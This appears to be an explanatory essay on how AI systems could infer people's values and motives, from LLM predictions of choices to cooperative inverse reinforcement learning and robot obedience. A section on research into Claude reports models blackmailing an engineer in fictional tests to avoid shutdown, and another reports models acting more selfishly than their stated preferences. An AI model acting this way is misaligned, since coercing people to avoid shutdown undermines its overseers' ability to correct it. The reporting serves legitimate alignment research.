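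The fitted weights are a readable summary of a model's behaviour, but they may not correspond to anything inside it. They predicted new answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, a fairly easy baseline to beat. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in a theory of human politeness may not be the best ones for describing a language model. Like an economist's utility function, the theory can usefully summarise choices whether or not the chooser has those goals.

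### Do language models know how people choose?

To infer what people value, a language model needs some idea of how they turn their wants into choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for this implicit model in two ways. First, they asked five language models to predict people's choices in the 9,831 problems that Peterson and colleagues had used, and compared the predictions with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher average payout. For example, someone following the rule would choose an even chance of $11 over a sure $5, though many people would take the $5.

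People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the choices themselves. The most accurate model's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and in some cases GPT-4 Turbo's predictions seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict what monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

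In the second test, the models inferred preferences from choices. In the original experiment, people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking one sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the choices involved electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings were less consistent with a rational model, and GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational model's (0.74 at best).

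These results fit together because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. The language models had learned how people interpret each other better than how people behave. This makes them good at drawing the conclusions a human observer would draw, but those conclusions can also assume too much rationality. However, results about sweets and gambles don't show what a language model has learned about addiction, and people have written a great deal about wanting to stop smoking and failing.

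Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Binz and colleagues have since shown with their model, Centaur, that further training on experimental results can make a language model much better at predicting people's choices. Most newer tests of general-purpose models measure the models' own choices rather than their predictions of what people would choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people make systematic mistakes.

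Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested why models choose as they do. According to a recent theory in economics, people who think of jam as a treat pay more attention to its quality, and those who think of it as a staple pay more attention to its price:

value of a jar = attention to quality × quality − attention to price × price

Sun and colleagues gave 12 models a choice between standard and premium versions of 100 products, and varied cues such as whether the purchase was a reward or a routine replacement. On average, a cue that suggested a treat more than doubled the chance of choosing the premium version, as the theory predicts. They then made small changes to the products' prices and quality and retested ten of the models to see what had caused the shift. In only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did the model become both less sensitive to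 price and more sensitive to quality. In 12%, both sensitivities moved in the opposite direction.

The models still responded to price and quality in an orderly way. Doubling the premium version's price relative to the standard one made them about 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely. If the theory is right about people, the models had learned how a treat affects people's choices without learning the process that causes this in people. A developer who inferred from a model's choices that it reasoned like a shopper might then mispredict its response to a new price.

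### Knowing, stating and acting

A language model may learn what people value, or give answers that express values of its own, without acting on either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated several models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used these estimates to predict how the models would play games. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than their answers had implied. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Their answers implied a fairly balanced split, but they earned a lot for themselves and left their partners with little.

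Anthropic found a more serious gap of this kind in its model Claude. In fictional tests, some versions of Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although they had been trained in helpful and harmless conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this. The researchers first tried the obvious one, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting a similar temptation. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%.

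They then produced new examples of the same kind in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI system resisted in both sets, so the improvement seems to come from the reasons, or some other difference in the quality of the answers, rather than from resisting itself.

But even good results on these tests could be misleading. Training on cases like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it.

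Training generalised better from examples in which a user, rather than Claude, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement on the tests from 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice as from 85 million tokens of cases resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in the audit. The content of the advice also mattered. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that revision, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

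In one experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In the same experiments, what models knew about the constitution did not always match what they said or did. Models that remembered more of it generally gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. However, reinforcement learning improved their memory of the constitution without improving those answers. Models also answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and in one test Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. It had apparently learned some of the values as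 facts about a character called Claude, and did not always act as that character.

Kutasov and colleagues studied mainly older and smaller models, and they say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a more cautious assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found several kinds of training that carried over and one that didn't. Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on their training carrying over.

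Lindsey also gives a reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the written text may omit much of what led to the answer. His team therefore looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour in the network's internal activity. Neuroeconomists hoped to use brain scans in a similar way, though researchers can observe and alter a network far more easily than a brain.

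### Reasons for acting and causes of action

The reasons that helped Claude were ethical justifications. For example, Claude might have been taught that blackmail is wrong because it violates someone's privacy and coerces them. This justification would be the same whether people usually resist such temptations or usually give in. A motivational model describes the causes of behaviour, such as a person being more likely to give in when she is tired, or underestimating in the morning how strongly she will be tempted in the evening. Kutasov and colleagues provide good evidence that teaching justifications can improve a model's behaviour, but they did not test whether the model understands what motivates the people it helps.

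To help Maya, an assistant would need to know about both values and her motives. Suppose its written values are to respect her choices and to care about her health, and one evening she asks it to order cigarettes. If she is misinformed, it can act on both values by telling her the true risk and letting her decide. If she is tempted, she already knows the risk, and the two values may conflict. The assistant can't tell from its written values whether she is misinformed or tempted. It could tell from a perfect account of her motives, but it couldn't decide from that account alone whether to place the order.

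## Would a fuller theory of motivation help, or is it enough to ask people?

The designers of Maya's assistant could give it a richer theory of motivation so that it can work out why she wants the cigarettes, or they could have it ask her. Asking looks simpler, but her answer is also behaviour that somebody has to interpret.

### Values as learned feelings

Sotala starts from the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. A reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. If eating is worth 10 and each step away from the food reduces this by 10%, standing one step away is worth 9 and two steps away 8.1. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations with similar rewards under one concept, and that people come to value the concept for its own sake. The brain may store much of this value as a good or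 bad feeling about the concept.

Such feelings predict some behaviour. Sotala cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images linked to health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. The feelings also change with a person's or animal's needs. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they begin to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state.

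An AI system built on this theory would first find out what a person finds rewarding, including food, emotions and moral approval. It would then map which feelings the person attaches to which concepts and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. That step is risky because the system could make almost any outcome rewarding by changing the person, like the helper that gives Maya a new craving. Sotala's safeguard is to judge the system's own actions by the person's existing values. If the craving conflicts with Maya's values, the system must not create it, though this protection is only as reliable as the system's map of her values.

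On Maya's map, "cigarette" might carry a pleasant feeling and "being a smoker" an unpleasant one. Sotala acknowledges that his theory doesn't fully explain why people act against desires like not wanting to be a smoker, and that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. He prioritizes what people like over what they merely want, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Prioritizing liking wouldn't help much here, because Maya enjoys the cigarette that tempts her.

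Stuart Armstrong tackled conflicting values more directly in a 2019 research agenda. He proposed collecting partial preferences, in which a person compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, and combining them into a utility function. People also have preferences about their preferences, which would affect how much the others count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maya's wish for a cigarette has a strength of 5 and her wish to be a non-smoker has a strength of 4. Counted equally, these wishes favour smoking by 1. If she also thinks that cravings should count for half, they favour abstaining by 1.5. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem doesn't rule this method out, because it uses her mental comparisons as well as her behaviour and adds assumptions about which comparisons count. But a designer still has to decide how to measure the strengths, and whether what she thinks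 about cravings in the morning may override a craving she has that evening.

People may also learn many of their values through language. Children hear adults call actions fair, selfish or brave, and praise or scolding attaches feelings to those words. If most values form this way, a language model that has learned from enough human writing may already have similar concepts, and its developers wouldn't have to write a theory of values. They would still have to get it to act on those concepts, which was the harder part in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. This hypothesis is speculative, and it also implies that repetition can change what people value. If years of advertising taught Maya to associate cigarettes with independence, a system that learned her values from her associations would treat that association as her own opinion.

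### Tastes, taboos and reasons

A single scale of value can hide differences between motives. One man avoids pork because his religion forbids it, and another because he dislikes the taste. Both order the chicken, and a utility function might assign pork the same low number for each. But the man who dislikes the taste might eat pork for $50, while the religious man might find the offer insulting. Knowing the religious man's reason also helps an observer predict what else he won't eat, while knowing that the other man dislikes the taste of pork helps little.

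Recording the kind of each value as well as its strength would show an assistant which values it could trade against money. The assistant might not need a psychologist's list of kinds, because it could in principle infer them from enough data about human behaviour. The list would still be useful for testing. A system that has learned someone's taste in films may have learned nothing about their religious commitments, and a tester without the list might not think to check.

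*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and argues for modelling the reasons behind preferences. It describes a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately by concepts such as beauty, health or honesty, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts on the result. Sometimes she can't complete the weighing, for example when she must choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function must score one option higher or score them equally. If they were equal, an extra $100 a year in either country would decide it, but she might well remain undecided. An AI system that modelled the three steps could recognise this and leave the decision to her, instead of choosing the option with the higher score.

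Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a research programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They call for "thick" models of value, which specify what can count as a value but not which values are right, much as grammar determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. A preference ranking doesn't meet this requirement because it mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure.

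Edelman and colleagues also think written principles are too loose. Suppose developers tell an AI system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help her pass by giving the answers, help her learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which it should do. This is a fair criticism of a bare list of principles, but Kutasov and colleagues' results with written ethical reasons suggest that ordinary text can give a model more guidance than the example implies.

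The most developed thick model comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely a means to something else. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." On reflection, they said they were attending to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combines these judgements into a graph and uses it to find the values participants collectively regard as wisest.

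In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people with opposing views will accept the method, but it doesn't show that the interviews uncovered values people already held, because an interviewer can suggest a consideration that a participant then accepts. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for values that people express in long conversations with AI systems, and list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question. They describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical.

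In a working draft from the same programme, Edelman and Zhi Xuan suggest that the older theories succeeded partly because votes, purchases and clicks were much easier to collect than information about shared values and beliefs. Language models can now interview people in large numbers. This makes the richer evidence easier to collect, so researchers might now use it, but the answers are no easier to interpret.

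### Do motives cause behaviour?

Psychologists disagree about what a fuller theory of motivation should include. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach argue that broad needs and motives, such as a need for competence, don't themselves cause behaviour. They propose explaining behaviour through simpler mental processes instead. In their account of curiosity, a person notices a gap in her knowledge, looks for the answer and finds it rewarding, so she expects more reward from the next answer.

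The article drew 25 commentaries. Defenders of needs and motives replied that a person will hardly notice or care about a gap unless she already wants to know something, so the account assumes the motive it was supposed to replace. They also pointed to studies in which training teachers to support pupils' autonomy reliably increased the pupils' motivation and engagement. These results are good evidence that autonomy is a useful concept for changing behaviour, but the word could still be a convenient name for several processes.

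This dispute may not matter to someone who only wants to predict whether pupils will do their homework, but it matters more to someone designing an assistant. If people have a basic need for autonomy, the assistant should protect their autonomy. If people are motivated only by the rewards they have learned to expect, the designer needs some other reason to stop the assistant from changing those expectations.

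Adding motives also makes a model harder to test. Suppose a model lists ten motives that Maya may or may not have, which allows 1,024 possible accounts of her. If half of them imply that she will buy cigarettes tonight, seeing her buy them leaves 512 accounts. Seeing her do the same on a hundred more identical evenings would not eliminate any others. Sotala's theory allows any concept to be a value, which suits the variety of human values but rules out very little.

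Psychology is more useful when it rules out some explanations of behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that many of their apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A commuter who takes her usual road out of habit may miss a faster one, but she saves the effort of planning a route every morning. Designers can use this assumption to work out which errors are likely, without relying on a list of known biases, which is bound to be incomplete. The assumption also rules out a perfect minimiser, a person who always chooses what she least wants, because nobody sensibly spends effort on that.

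The paper adds that a system using this assumption would give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. That seems reasonable for a chess move, but it is a normative assumption when applied to what somebody values. It also doesn't reliably help with Maya, who may think for an hour in the evening and still buy the packet.

### When a robot should disobey

A system needs less psychology if the person is trying to teach it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They modelled a person and a robot as partners in a game who share a reward function, which the person knows and the robot has to learn. Both do better if the robot learns what the person wants, so she has a reason to make it clear.

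Suppose a gardener has one can of water each morning, and values watering her roses at 3, her tomatoes at 2 and the weeds at 0. A robot is learning her values by watching her. If she ignored the robot, she would always water the roses, and it would never learn that the tomatoes matter more than the weeds. If the robot will soon take over with several cans, it is worth watering the tomatoes once to teach it this, even though she loses 1 point of value that morning. But a robot that didn't realise she was teaching might conclude that she had changed her mind about the roses. Cooperation makes her behaviour more informative if the robot has the right model of how she teaches.

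The partners can also communicate through orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot either obeys or does what it infers she would prefer. The paper proves that a robot that has a correct model of her and properly accounts for its own uncertainty never does worse on average than an obedient one, and eventually does better unless she always gives the best order.

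Suppose a woman values coffee one unit more than tea and follows the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 1, so she orders coffee 73% of the time. An obedient robot brings her tea the other 27% of the time, so she loses an average of 0.27 units per order. A robot that has learned her taste brings coffee every time, and so disobeys 27% of her orders. With a beta of 0.5, she would order tea 38% of the time. The robot would then have more to gain by disobeying, but it would need more orders to learn what she likes.

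The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. She might make no mistakes and order tea on the 27% of days when the weather is hot. A robot that doesn't consider the weather sees the same orders, treats her tea orders as mistakes and brings coffee. Its disobedience now leaves her worse off by an average of 0.27 per order.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where a person's wants depended on ten features of each option. A robot whose model left out some of these features could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features still learned to outperform an obedient one, and it obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This supports a richer model of what people might want, but not necessarily of how they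 might err, because a robot that can attribute orders to more kinds of error has more reasons to disobey them.

If a robot simply acts on the values that best fit the orders, a wrong beta only rescales those values and doesn't change its choices. A wrong beta can change the choices of a robot that also uses prior knowledge. Suppose its prior is that 90% of people prefer tea by 1 and the rest prefer coffee by 1. After this woman orders coffee once, the robot calculates a 23% chance that she prefers coffee if it assumes a beta of 1, and a 69% chance if it assumes a beta of 3. It would bring her tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

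Another advantage of the simpler robot is that it can sometimes detect that its model is wrong. After a single order, it should agree with the order if any values its model allows would make that order the best choice. Suppose a robot assumes that people want either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible. Neither preference makes a medium cup the best choice, so an order for one shows that the model is missing something. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking how many its model could explain. If too many were unexplained, the robot kept obeying. It did better than a robot that didn't check when the model was missing features, and just as well when no features were missing.

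Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. But Maya gives conflicting instructions. In the morning she tells the assistant not to order cigarettes that night, even if she asks, and in the evening she asks. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction would order them, while one that honours earlier commitments would refuse. A designer can choose either rule without a theory of motivation, but must still decide whether Maya's morning or evening instruction takes priority.

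### What instructions leave out

Even undisputed instructions are incomplete. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026), a paper on household robots, gives the example of someone who tells a robot to prepare an apple. The robot still has to decide whether to wash or cut the apple and where to put it. People differ about such details and seldom state them, though their past behaviour may reveal them.

Speakers also leave things out because they assume the listener knows their goal. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* describes a system that works out a person's goal before it plans what to do. On a test of cooperative household tasks, the system did better than those trained to go straight from an instruction to an action. This is evidence that inferring goals explicitly can help, even without a theory of habit or temptation.

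*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell an agent what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is good or bad. Which is better depends on how much the agent will have to decide alone. "Take the coast road" is an efficient instruction to a supervised driver. If the road may be closed and the driver can't ask you what to do, it is more useful to say that you would rather see the sea than arrive early.

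People can also explain the purpose of their instructions. *Distill* (2026) describes an interface that prompts them to reflect on why they want each step. In one study, participants instructed a hospital robot whose task was to make sure a patient had ibuprofen and an intensive-care doctor had an X-ray file. A participant might tell the robot to collect the ibuprofen from a nurse. If the patient already has some, a robot that has been given the purpose can skip the trip, while one that strictly follows the instruction will still go.

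Questions can help even when a robot learns mainly by watching. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) explains that a demonstration shows a robot how to do a task but not what matters about it. If someone always carries a cup in her left hand and keeps it away from a laptop, the robot may learn that the hand matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identified what its demonstrations hadn't covered well enough, explained the gap in words and asked for demonstrations to fill it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, it learned people's rewards significantly better than when it made random requests or watched passively.

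A designer can also reduce what a system has to learn by narrowing its job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, negotiated by the people affected, instead of trying to satisfy all of a user's preferences. A shopping assistant's standards might require it to give accurate health information, respect spending limits and place lawful orders. It could then serve Maya without deciding whether she is better off smoking. The people who wrote the standards would have to decide how far to respect her evening request, but they could do so openly and for everyone in her position.

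### How much theory does an answer need?

Edelman and colleagues argue that asking already requires a theory of value. One could ask infinitely many questions about someone's preferences, so somebody has to choose a few. To learn whether a person values integrity, one might ask whether she would keep a promise under pressure, but only someone who understands integrity would know to ask that. The questioner does need this understanding, but it doesn't have to be explicit. Good friends often know what to ask without a theory, and a language model may have learned some of this skill from human writing.

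The assistant also needs some idea of why people answer as they do. Suppose it thinks Maya is equally likely to be contented or tempted, and it asks whether she wants to stop smoking. If 90% of tempted smokers would say yes, and 40% of contented smokers would too, perhaps to avoid a lecture, then a yes raises the chance that she is tempted to 69%. If only 10% of contented smokers would say yes, the same answer raises it to 90%.

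The assistant could rely less on this assumption by asking instead whether she would pay for a box that locks the packet away until morning. If half of tempted smokers and 2% of contented ones would say yes, a yes raises the chance that she is a tempted smoker to 96%. A no lowers it only to 34%, because many tempted smokers don't expect to need the box. The question works well because its designer understood something about temptation.

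If Maya is misinformed, the assistant has less to interpret. It can ask how dangerous she thinks smoking is, correct her if she is wrong, and ask whether she still wants the cigarettes. It doesn't need to know how she came to be mistaken.

If a smoker is likely to be tempted at night, the assistant can ask her at noon which of her orders to follow then. This also takes very little psychology. But she has to answer at a particular time, as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, and her answer at noon, hours before the cigarette, may differ from the one she would give that night.
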